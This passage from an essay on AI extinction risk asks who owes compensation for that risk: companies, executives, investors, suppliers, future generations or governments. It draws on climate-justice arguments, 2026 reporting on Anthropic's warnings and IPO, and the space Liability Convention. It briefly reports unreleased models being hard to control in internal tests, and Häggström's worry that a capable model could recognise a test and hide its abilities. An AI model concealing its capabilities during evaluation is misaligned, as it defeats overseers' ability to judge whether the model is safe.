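AI companies would struggle to plead ignorance (see the next section). Bostrom and colleagues were circulating their argument about compensation in 2016. A company could more plausibly say that it knew only that its systems might be dangerous. Caney thinks that people who had reason to think emissions might change the climate should pay less than people who knew that they did, but he finds no obvious answer to how much less. The question is easier for AI because the compensation is for the risk itself, so the amount already depends on the size of the risk. A company whose evidence pointed to a 10% chance of extinction owes about ten times as much as one whose evidence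 pointed to 1%.

Fletcher also accepts compulsion and unavoidable ignorance as excuses. In one of his examples, a gunman climbs onto a cab and the driver jumps out, leaving the cab to roll towards a crowd. Fletcher thinks the driver should not have to pay. AI companies sometimes say they have to build dangerous systems because a less careful competitor otherwise will. That might be a reason to go ahead, but it is a weak claim of compulsion. The driver was trying to save his life and had not sought out the gunman, whereas an AI company chose to compete and would lose its chance of profit if it stopped.

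Caney thinks nobody should have to pay for emissions if paying would push them below a decent standard of living. He points out that in 2006 China emitted more carbon dioxide than the United States in total, but only 4.7 tonnes per person against 19.3. Without cheap energy, some people could not afford heating. But nobody needs to build superintelligence to meet their basic needs, and the people building it are among the richest in the world, so this exemption would not cover them.

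AI companies could be too poor in another sense, since they would owe about $820 trillion for even a 1% risk to everyone alive. But Caney's exemption protects poor people's standard of living, and a company has none to protect. If the debt bankrupts it, its shareholders lose only their shares. Excusing companies would also encourage the wrong behaviour. Knight (2011), in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged*, objects that Caney's exemption gives poor people a licence to pollute, for example by burning coal when clean energy costs only slightly more. Caney replied that people are responsible for how they use the emissions they need. Knight's objection is much stronger against exempting a company, which could keep few assets on purpose and take larger risks because of the exemption. Insolvency would still make the debt hard to collect, which a later section discusses, but it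 does not show that someone else owed the money from the beginning.

### How innocent future people are

Future people could not have built AI, stopped it or voted on it, but some of them are more closely connected to the risk than this suggests.

Heirs are the clearest case of future people who could owe compensation. Suppose the founder of an AI company never pays what he owes and leaves his fortune to a granddaughter born after the transition. She imposed no risk, but part of her inheritance should have gone to the girl. Mintz-Woo and Leroux treat the heirs of polluters, and firms that polluted under earlier managers, like the polluters themselves. That seems right for the inherited money, but it gives the girl no claim on people who inherited nothing from the founder.

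More puzzlingly, many future people will exist only because of the risky course. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, and an event as large as the arrival of superintelligence would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or so, almost nobody alive would have existed if governments had stopped the technology. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Corvino describes it as the "thorniest philosophical dilemma" in the debate about how ambitious climate policy should be.

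A person can owe their existence to an act without being responsible for it. Suppose a power company carelessly causes a citywide blackout, during which two strangers meet, and they later have a daughter. She would not exist without the blackout, but it would be absurd to make her help pay for the food that spoiled.

Non-identity can also be used to argue against charging future people. Caney argues that people alive now haven't benefited from past industrialisation, because benefiting means being better off than one would otherwise have been, and without industrialisation they would not have existed. Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, reply that someone could also benefit by being brought into a good state, such as a long and comfortable life, even if they would otherwise never have lived. If Barry and Kirby are right, future people could count as beneficiaries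 of the risky course, and anyone who accepts the beneficiary-pays principle would have a competing reason to charge them.

The non-identity problem also threatens the objection in another way. Whether exposed people get priority in claiming cosmic resources could itself affect who is born. Someone could then argue that a settler with a small share has no complaint, because under a fairer rule someone else would have been born instead of her.

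This reply would excuse too much. By the same reasoning, the present generation could use up everything on Earth and wrong nobody, as long as doing so changed who was born. The reply also leaves out that someone has to enforce the priority year after year. Barry and Kirby point out that once a person exists, the policies in force during her life can make her better or worse off in the ordinary way. If a guardian on a probe turns the settler away from an empty planet, she is worse off than if it had let her stay, and she is the same person in both cases.

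### Whether future people should pay if nobody else can

The case for charging future people is better if they pay only what those who impose the risk cannot. Caney thinks that the wealthy should pay the costs that the polluter-pays principle cannot cover, and that those whose wealth came about unjustly should contribute more. He answers the objection that the wealthy aren't at fault by arguing that when the people at fault can't pay, someone innocent will still bear the cost. If the wealthy don't pay, either the poor will or the victims will go uncompensated. He adds that if someone in the next seat suddenly falls ill, a person well placed to help should do so, even though he didn't cause the illness.

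This is a serious challenge to the objection in the case of AI. Suppose the companies have paid everything they own and the girl has received a tenth of what she is owed. She is as innocent as anyone born later, and if later generations are vastly richer than people today, they could easily make up the difference. Fletcher's theory also allows this, since excusing the person who imposed a risk doesn't cancel the victim's right. He suggests that victims of nonreciprocal risks might have a priority claim in a social insurance scheme.

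But a duty to help depends on how badly someone needs help. The diner is ill, whereas the girl, if she is alive to be paid, is unhurt and may have an income of $40,000 a year from the general growth in wealth. Mintz-Woo makes a similar point about climate change: even if rich countries have a duty to deal with problems they didn't cause, they should start with the most urgent ones, which may not be climate problems. Future people with money to spare might find better uses for it than giving more to survivors of the transition who are already well off. The reserve duty also falls on the wealthy, whenever they were born, so the owners of successful AI companies would have to pay before a settler of average means, and so might the girl herself if she already held a galaxy.

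Caney opposes simply leaving climate change to richer future generations. He says that prevention costs less than adapting later, and that it is wrong to let people come to harm with the intention of compensating them afterwards. Neither reason protects future people from being charged once the AI transition is over and humanity has survived, because by then there is nothing left to prevent. But they are reasons not to plan now on charging future people. A government that allowed a dangerous project because future people could pay the compensation would be doing what Caney warns against.

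The economist and philosopher John Broome is more willing to charge future people. In his proposal, which Mintz-Woo describes, people today cut emissions and make up for the cost by leaving less to their successors, such as fewer roads and bridges. Future people would bear the cost but still be better off, because a stable climate is worth more to them than the roads and bridges. Broome thinks it would be better for the present generation to bear the cost itself, but doubts that it will.

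A similar bargain over AI would pay people today for accepting a slower and safer transition, which some of them might not live to see completed. Future people would benefit from the safety they paid for. They would gain nothing from compensating survivors for a danger that has already passed, so Broome's proposal does little to support charging them for that.

### Polluter pays, then receives

Mintz-Woo and Leroux include beneficiaries differently. Under their "polluter pays, then receives" principle, polluters first compensate everyone they have harmed, and then people who happened to gain from the pollution pay the polluters. The aim is to give polluters an accurate picture of all their activity's effects, good and bad.

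The payment depends on dividing each winner's gain in two. Let π(*a*, *C*) be what a farmer earns by farming in way *a* in climate *C*. The climate changes to *C*′ and she changes her methods to *a*′. Her total gain is

π(*a*′, *C*′) − π(*a*, *C*) = [π(*a*, *C*′) − π(*a*, *C*)] + [π(*a*′, *C*′) − π(*a*, *C*′)].

A beneficiary's passive gain is what she would have received without changing anything, and her active gain is what she gets by adapting. In one example, better weather would have added $10,000 a year to a farmer's income with her old crops, and switching crops added another $15,000. The farmer owes the $10,000 but keeps the $15,000, because she earned it and because taking it would discourage people from adapting. For a settler in space, an allotted star might be a passive gain, while whatever she builds there is an active one.

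Where the money goes depends on the polluter:

| The polluter | Who compensates the victims | Where the passive gains go |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay and does | The polluter | To the polluter, once the victims have been paid |
| Tries to pay but can't pay in full | The polluter, with help from the winners | To the victims until they have been paid in full, then to the polluter |
| Refuses to pay | The winners | To the victims |
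| No longer exists | The winners | To the victims |

Winners never owe more than their passive gains. Mintz-Woo adds, in Princeton University's account of the paper, that polluters could use the payments to compensate victims more fully or to adapt to climate change themselves.

In a footnote about incentives, Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which charging a useful research project only for its risk stops it. The scheme solves this problem. If the benefits are passive gains and the outsiders pay for them, the operator gains 0.5 from the project, pays 1 for the risk and receives 5 from the outsiders. This leaves it with 4.5, so it goes ahead.

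This is less reassuring when the benefits are enormous. The polluter's reward depends on what the winners gained, not on what the polluter paid. In the climate case this hardly matters, because the harm is far larger than the benefits. With AI, the benefits could be far larger than the debt. Suppose extinction would be a loss of 10 to people alive now, and the passive gains of later generations would be 1,000. A company that imposes a risk *p* pays the survivors 10*p*/(1 − *p*) and receives 1,000. It makes a profit at any risk below about 99%, leaving aside its other costs and its owners' wish to stay alive.

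Most of this absurd result comes from comparing the future with a world that never builds AI. If the real alternative was the same technology ten years later with better precautions, *C* in the formula should be that slower world. A person born in 2300 gains very little from those ten years, so she owes the company very little for its haste. The formula also may not apply to her, because π(*a*, *C*) has no value for her if she would not have existed in the slower world. Mintz-Woo and Leroux mostly discuss countries and industries, which would exist either way.

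They also assume that the polluter's only wrong was leaving the costs with other people. If the act itself was wrong, they think it plausible that society should not reward it. Wang (2021), in *Climate Injustice*, goes further, objecting that emitters never intended to lengthen anyone's growing season and that paying them would make pollution cheaper. Intentions don't matter much to a principle about incentives, and AI companies usually say that they intend to benefit humanity. The objection about making pollution cheaper is harder to answer when the company was reckless.

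A reckless company would probably fail the principle's conditions. The principle assumes that imposing the risk is permissible, but it is wrong to impose a large and avoidable risk of extinction on billions of people without their consent. The company also couldn't fully compensate its victims if the risk was so high that no sum would be enough, as was the case above one in six for the woman in the previous section's example. Repayment is easier to defend for a company that took every reasonable precaution, kept the risk very small and paid for it in advance. Such a company would resemble the captain at the dock, who was right to stay but still had to pay. Even then, the company would pay the girl first, and future people would repay the company later.

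Under the principle, future people pay the girl directly if the companies refuse or have disappeared. Refusal is the more worrying case, because a company that expects future people to pay instead has less reason to pay. Mintz-Woo and Leroux want the law to compel companies that refuse. If that fails and future people pay, they should at least take over the girl's claim against the company and its owners, just as an insurer that pays for a burnt house can seek repayment from the arsonist.

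## What AI companies and their investors owe

The girl in the village can say that AI companies endangered her, but a company acts only through people. Founders and executives choose what to build, engineers build it, shareholders pay for it, and other firms supply the chips and computing power. What each morally owes her depends on how much they controlled the danger, what they knew about it, what they gained, and whether they could have taken a safer course.

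### What the companies knew

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers think their technology might kill everyone before about 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads oversight research there, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

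City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low, but worries about superintelligence that emerges once AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. If he is right, AI companies have so far incurred only a small part of the debt, and they could avoid most of it by not using AI systems in this way.

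Some better-known people have given similar figures. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%, and that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. It also reports that Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which might include disasters that leave survivors. These are personal judgments about somewhat different events, so their average would mean little.

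Anthropic published the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public on 26 October 2026. In it, Nolan reports, the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside the company share this concern. It also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that Anthropic also admitted that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures.

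Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because disappointed shareholders find it harder to sue a company that warned them. Anthropic's prospectus therefore doesn't show how likely the company thinks extinction is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company plays the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. But the prospectus makes it hard for Anthropic, or for anyone who bought its shares afterwards, to claim they didn't know about the risk.

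A month later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. The sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. If so, a company can put the girl at risk by training a model that it never sells.

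Critics say that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. That doesn't fit Coxon very well, since he left two months before he would have received his shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport raises a more serious doubt in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, where he argues that agents built on language models can't become superintelligent on their own. If he is right, the risk is much smaller than Hubinger thinks, and the companies owe much less. But they can't easily use his doubts as an excuse, because they have seen their unreleased models and he hasn't.

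Charging Anthropic more than its rivals because its employees speak more openly would also be a mistake. Companies would respond by telling their staff to keep quiet. Handfield and Pisciotta defend a standard based on what a reasonable person would have concluded from the evidence, and a rival with similar models has similar evidence whether or not anyone there talks about it.

### The taxi driver and the Faust parameter

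In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi as a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5.

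Häggström points out three differences. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI model. The model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it puts eight billion lives at stake instead of four. And the driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. His claim is least convincing about the benefits. If a passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, jumping the gap might be sensible, and AI companies could say their situation is more like that.

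Some chance of extinction must be low enough to ignore, since even crossing a street could conceivably start a chain of events that ends in a world war. Häggström would not object to a chance of 10^-30. A chance of one in a million already means 8,000 expected deaths, although he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI development. In 2023 Aaronson put his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it.

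Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude and Gemini. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98^*n*, which falls below one half at the 35th release. For the total risk of 35 releases to stay under 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

This calculation treats the risks from each release as independent, which they may not be. If the main uncertainty is whether current safety methods work at all, surviving one release is some evidence that the next will be safe, and the total risk grows more slowly. More capable models could also be more dangerous than earlier ones, which would make the total grow faster. Either way, the objection applies to a company that says its latest model adds only a little risk and ignores earlier and later releases,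 but not to Aaronson, whose 2% was for AI development as a whole.

A Faust parameter is also about whether the work should go ahead, not who should pay for the risk. The ship's captain in the Minnesota case was right to stay at the dock, but the ship's owner still had to pay for the damage. If a life is valued at $10 million, the payment for a 2% risk is about $204,000 to each survivor. Aaronson treats the Faust parameter as a matter of individual judgment, so his willingness to run the risk can't cancel anyone else's claim.

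Häggström doesn't give his own Faust parameter, but he thinks the present risk is well above 10%, far above any level he would accept. He says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doesn't think their current tests can show this, partly because a sufficiently capable model could recognise a test and hide what it can do.

### The companies' defence

Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders in a letter that they had started the company largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and "avoid its dangers" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The argument behind this is that the world is safer if at least one leading developer is careful, because that company can discover dangers early, develop safety methods that its rivals copy, and tell governments what to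 expect.

A careful AI company may argue that its work lowers the total risk of extinction. If it does, the company has a better defence than most people who impose risks. Suppose the chance of extinction would be 12% without the company and is 10% with it. Because extinction would kill everybody, the company has lowered the risk for each person. On McCarthy's theory, it has left each person's prospects better than they would have been and owes them nothing for the risk. By contrast, a fire service that burns a strip of forest to protect a region from wildfires makes nearly everyone safer but may endanger one farmhouse, and the farmer can reasonably ask for compensation.

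The trouble is that nobody knows whether the careful company has brought the risk down from 12% or up from 8%. Another strong competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI speed up its own development, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. That is close to the process Hubinger fears most. Coxon, for his part, did not call the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI fake. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports his view that it is inadequate to the pressure the companies are under. A company that wants to be excused from an enormous debt, and that holds most of the relevant evidence, should have to prove that it makes the world safer. (Whether it owes less because someone else would have built the technology anyway is a question about how to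 divide the debt.)

The companies can also say that people are dying without superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares developing it to a dangerous operation on a heart patient who would otherwise die soon, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them, reverse ageing, and help to prevent wars and engineered epidemics. In his simplest model, a person has *T*₀ years left without superintelligence and *T*₁ years if it goes well. Launching it increases the person's life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 1 − *T*₀/*T*₁.

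| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if it goes well | Highest risk that still raises life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 65 | 85 | 24% |
| 10 | 30 | 67% |

The first two rows are Bostrom's. The last two apply his formula to a child and to someone of about 80, and show how much people's interests differ. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to everyone's life, a 40% risk is a good bet for the older person and a bad one for the child.

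The model also compares launching immediately with never launching, but few people who want more caution want a permanent ban. When Bostrom allows for delay, he often recommends it. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research halves it every year, the best wait is 2.6 years. If it starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. An AI company can't use this model to defend launching immediately when waiting a few years would remove most of the danger.

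Bostrom sets aside the interests of future generations, and his simplest model treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. He accepts that most people don't think this way, since few would take a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. He also models people who value each extra year less than the one before, which tends to lengthen the recommended delays.

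Even so, the argument could greatly reduce the debt, because several centuries of healthy life are worth far more than $101,000. But if the girl's family can't afford the treatment, she has borne the risk for other people's benefit.

### Executives, staff and suppliers

The people who run AI companies have the most control and can hardly say they didn't know about the risk. Their best excuse is that slowing down alone would be no safer, because a competitor would take the lead. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. A month earlier, Anthropic had suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and the slowdown could be enforced,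 according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the whole frontier by itself.

So the companies know of a safer course but say that they can't take it alone. That is probably true of a general slowdown, but they can take some precautions alone. Anthropic, for example, told Mills that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Newport thinks the companies could do much more on their own. He wants them to stop building agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few restrictions, and he expects this to cost them almost no revenue. He may be right about current sales, but a company that expects to fall behind unless AI automates its research would probably see giving up long-running agents as a much larger loss. An executive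 has a partial excuse if he takes the precautions his company can take alone and presses for joint action on the rest. The excuse is weaker if he mentions the need for a joint slowdown only to explain why he hasn't slowed down.

Anthropic's executives also can't say that the law obliges them to put profit first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. The girl is one of those people, though she can't sue to enforce this duty because Delaware law leaves that to shareholders.

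Most employees have much less control than executives. An engineer who leaves can be replaced, and a cook in the company canteen has no influence over the models. Senior researchers are harder to replace, and if several hundred of them refused to train a model, the company would have to listen. They also know more and often own valuable shares. Signing a letter uses some of that influence, but it is a smaller sacrifice than Coxon made. Safety researchers may owe nothing if their work lowers the risk, but safety work can also help a company launch a dangerous model sooner.

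Chip makers and cloud companies have less control over AI than its developers, because they don't decide how models are trained, but they have much more than an electricity company has over how its customers use power. They could argue that they only sell general-purpose equipment, but the size of their AI customers weakens that argument. Anthropic has made $750 billion in computing commitments, according to Mills, and some of its contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. Ortutay reports Anthropic's warning that it might be unable to train competitive models without enough computing power. Suppliers on this scale know what their equipment is used for, profit even if the models disappoint, and could make their contracts conditional on safety tests. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic.

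### Shareholders and limited liability

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Ordinary shares have one vote each, and the shares held mostly by strategic business partners have almost no votes. The founders are therefore responsible mainly because they run the company, and they would be even if they had never invested in it.

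Early backers rarely run a company, but it may never get started without them, and they can gain a lot from it. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* mentions that the University of Michigan turned an early investment of $20 million in OpenAI into $2 billion. What such a backer owes depends partly on what it knew when it invested. If it could not have known about the harm, Caney's rule would still let the girl claim up to the amount it gained. That cap does not apply if the backer understood the danger and funded the work anyway.

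Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, has said his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that people can fairly criticise him for investing. If the spending reduces the risk, it benefits everyone he helped expose to it, and many of them might well prefer a safer world to a share of his profits. But he decides how much to spend and on what, which a debtor normally doesn't.

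People who save through index funds are in a different position, because the fund buys whatever is in the index. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and will join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December. Products with more than $800 billion in assets track the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Someone with $50,000 in such a fund will own about $375 of Anthropic. Revell expects many Americans to get a stake in the same way through their pension plans (*Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026), and some of them will never find out that they own one.

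This saver has no real control. If she sold her shares, somebody else would buy them, and Anthropic would have the same amount of money. If she owes anything, it is at most her profit on the $375. She is also exposed to the risk, so on the 1% estimate she has her own claim for $101,000.

Under limited liability, people with claims against a company can take the company's property but not its shareholders' other property. An investor who pays $1,000 for shares can lose no more than that, even if the company owes trillions. She can normally also keep the profit from shares she sold before the company failed. Limited liability doesn't cover people's own wrongdoing, so a court can hold an executive personally liable for a wrong he committed. In rare cases, a court can also make owners pay a company's debts if they used the company as a sham.

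There are good reasons for limited liability. Without it, the saver would have to investigate every company in her fund, because she could lose her house over any one of them. Banks that lend to a company know the rule and can charge more interest or ask for guarantees. But the girl never agreed to do business with Anthropic and could not negotiate terms, so the usual defence of the rule is much weaker in her case. A shareholder can't settle what he morally owes her by pointing out that she can't sue him. This makes little difference to the saver, who owes so little anyway, but an early backer who has sold his shares for billions could be keeping money he ought to pay.

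### Whether investors should keep their gains

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, wants people worldwide to own shares in the companies that develop advanced AI. Governments would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or impose confiscatory taxes. He argues that property rights are already well established, and that powerful people will respect those rights if they own shares themselves. He also thinks ownership would be less unequal than under an American government project. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, he puts world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and no one else would score about 0.96.

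The girl's family cannot afford shares. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy them for people like her. But these buyers would then be paying the founders and early investors full price for a share of the benefits that, according to the argument in his 2018 chapter, she should receive as compensation.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, objected that the proposal would reward the wrong people. He thinks the founders and early investors of these companies have made the world worse by raising the risk of extinction, and he finds it unfair for them to end up with extra influence over the universe or extremely high returns. He also thinks rewarding them would encourage others to do the same. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he didn't want to contribute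 to the risk. When he wrote his objection, the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion.

Bostrom replied that the economy doesn't generally reward people according to whether they raise or lower the risk of extinction. Because investors put in their time and money under the existing rules, he thinks there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains retroactively. He added that prevailing norms still seem to favour helping to develop AI, and that praise and blame may be a better way to respond to what people did. He said governments could also raise taxes on the very largest fortunes, for example with an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion or 1% of GDP. Rates close to 100% would be confiscation and contradict his proposal.

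The objection that a charge would be retroactive confiscation is fair for investors who had no reason to expect one, but much weaker for those who knew about the danger. If a factory owner knowingly poisons a river and his neighbours ask him to pay for clean water, he can't complain that there was no law against it at the time. He already had a moral reason to compensate them when he polluted the river. The date of the investment also matters. People who bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 did so after the company had warned of existential risks in its prospectus. A government that announced a charge now could apply it to future gains without changing the rules retroactively.

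Bostrom's tax would do little to compensate people for the risk of extinction. A founder who made $1.5 trillion would pay an extra $50 billion, or about $6 for each person alive, and would pay the same if the fortune came from a perfectly safe invention. A charge for the risk would have to single out the companies that imposed that risk, so it would closely resemble the special tax that Bostrom wants governments to promise never to introduce.

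## What governments and their publics owe

A government could collect what AI companies owe the girl in the village, but it might also owe her compensation itself. Some governments add to the danger through their own actions, and those with AI companies on their territory could stop the companies but haven't. Whatever a government pays comes from its taxpayers, so it also matters whether they share the responsibility.

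### What states do and what they leave undone

The US government once took a chance with everyone's lives directly. Häggström recounts that before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project could not quite rule out that the explosion would set the atmosphere on fire and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The government went ahead with the test. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. But Handfield and Pisciotta defend a standard that judges an act by the evidence available at the time. By that standard, the later discovery doesn't excuse the government, although it would have owed very little if the risk was tiny.

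With AI, states mostly act through companies. Governments subsidise these companies, buy from them, help them build and urge them to hurry. The American plan is officially called *Winning the Race*, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies. In September 2026 some industry leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and the Trump administration refused. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Later that month he repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

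Some of these acts add much more to the danger than others. A ministry that buys chatbots for its staff gives a developer a little revenue. Helping companies build data centres matters more, because computing power limits what they can train. Racing could matter most, since a company has less reason to wait for safety research if it knows its government wants it to hurry.

A government can reply that a rival state would build the technology anyway. Companies say the same about each other, but a company that can't slow down alone can ask its government to negotiate a joint slowdown, while a government has nobody else to ask. It has a fair excuse if it has seriously offered a joint slowdown and its rival has refused, but not if it has rejected a slowdown without making an offer.

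States also remove rules on AI or fail to pass them. According to CGTN (2026), Trump scrapped his predecessor's order on AI oversight, which had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, on his first day back in office. Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that congressional committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Scrapping a rule is an act and failing to vote on one is an omission, but both leave a company equally free, so it would be odd if the girl's claim depended on which of them happened.

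Not every failure to regulate creates a debt, though. Azerbaijan doesn't owe compensation for failing to regulate Californian companies, because it has no power over them. Suppose a landlord lets his barn to a man who fills it with fireworks. The neighbours can fairly blame the landlord if he knows what is in the barn, could evict the tenant and keeps taking the rent. They can't blame the farmer across the road, who may know just as much but can't evict anyone. The US government is like the landlord. It has heard the companies' own warnings, could stop them from training models in Texas or California, and collects taxes from them.

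The state also protects the companies from interference. If the girl's uncle travelled to Texas and chained himself to the gates of a data centre, the police would remove him. They would also remove him from the gates of a bakery, and that alone wouldn't make the state responsible for what the bakery sells. But people give up the right to stop dangerous activities by force because they expect the state to stop them. If a government has good evidence that a project could kill everyone, lets it continue and removes anybody who tries to stop it, the government has become a risk imposer, even if it never funds the project.

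States differ greatly in how much they could have prevented. Britain hosts the headquarters of Google DeepMind but not of its American parent company, so it could stop some of the work. A country whose factories make essential chips or chipmaking machines could slow all developers by refusing to export them, even if it has no AI developer of its own, though this doesn't settle how large a share of the debt it owes. Azerbaijan can do little except press other governments to act, and if it does that, it probably owes the girl nothing for the risk.

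### The precedent of space law

Governments have already accepted responsibility for dangerous private ventures in space. Von der Dunk (2011), in *The Origins of Authorisation*, traces this responsibility to a Cold War argument in which the Soviet Union opposed any private activity in space and the United States did not. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allowed private activity, but Article VI made states internationally responsible for national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. It also requires private bodies to have "authorization and continuing supervision" from their state (reprinted in UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, *International Space Law*, 2025). IISL's *Responsibility in Space Law* adds that the acts of private bodies count as acts of the state, so a government can't disclaim responsibility for a rocket because a company launched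 it.

The Liability Convention of 1972 makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the injured country doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A launching state is any state that launches the object, procures the launch, or has its territory or facility used for it. If several states launch an object together, the injured country can collect the whole sum from any of them, and they can agree on how to share the cost. For damage in space, a state pays only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault.

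Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention* lists only one claim under these rules. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canada made a claim, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

A similar treaty for AI would make a government liable for any model it had commissioned and any model that a company, domestic or foreign, trained on its territory. People abroad wouldn't have to find out which laboratory was careless or how its safety tests worked. This would help the girl, who can't investigate a company in San Francisco.

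The reasons for the rule also apply to AI. A family in northern Canada could not avoid the satellite, had no say in the launch and could hardly have gathered evidence inside the Soviet space programme.

But a model is harder to locate than a rocket. A company might train it in Texas and run a copy in a data centre in Norway for a customer in Brazil. If all three countries counted as launching states, the girl's government could demand the full amount from Norway, which might have had no influence over the training. An AI treaty would probably have to put most of the liability on the state where the model was trained, since that state could have prevented all the later copies.

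Even then, the girl could not claim compensation for exposure alone, because the Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury, other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. A satellite that passes safely over Canada creates no claim, however likely it was to fall. The convention is therefore a good precedent for holding states responsible for private companies, but it does not support requiring payment for risk alone.

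The girl also couldn't bring a claim herself. It would have to go through diplomatic channels, and normally her own government would present it. If the two governments couldn't agree within a year, either could ask for a three-member commission, whose decision would bind them only if they had agreed to be bound. Azerbaijan's government is authoritarian, and the convention doesn't require it to pass the money on to her.

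Governments may also have accepted strict rules for space because they expected to be able to afford the claims. The bill for a 1% risk of extinction would be $820 trillion, so a state with a large AI industry would be unlikely to sign a treaty that didn't cap its liability.

### AI law in December 2026

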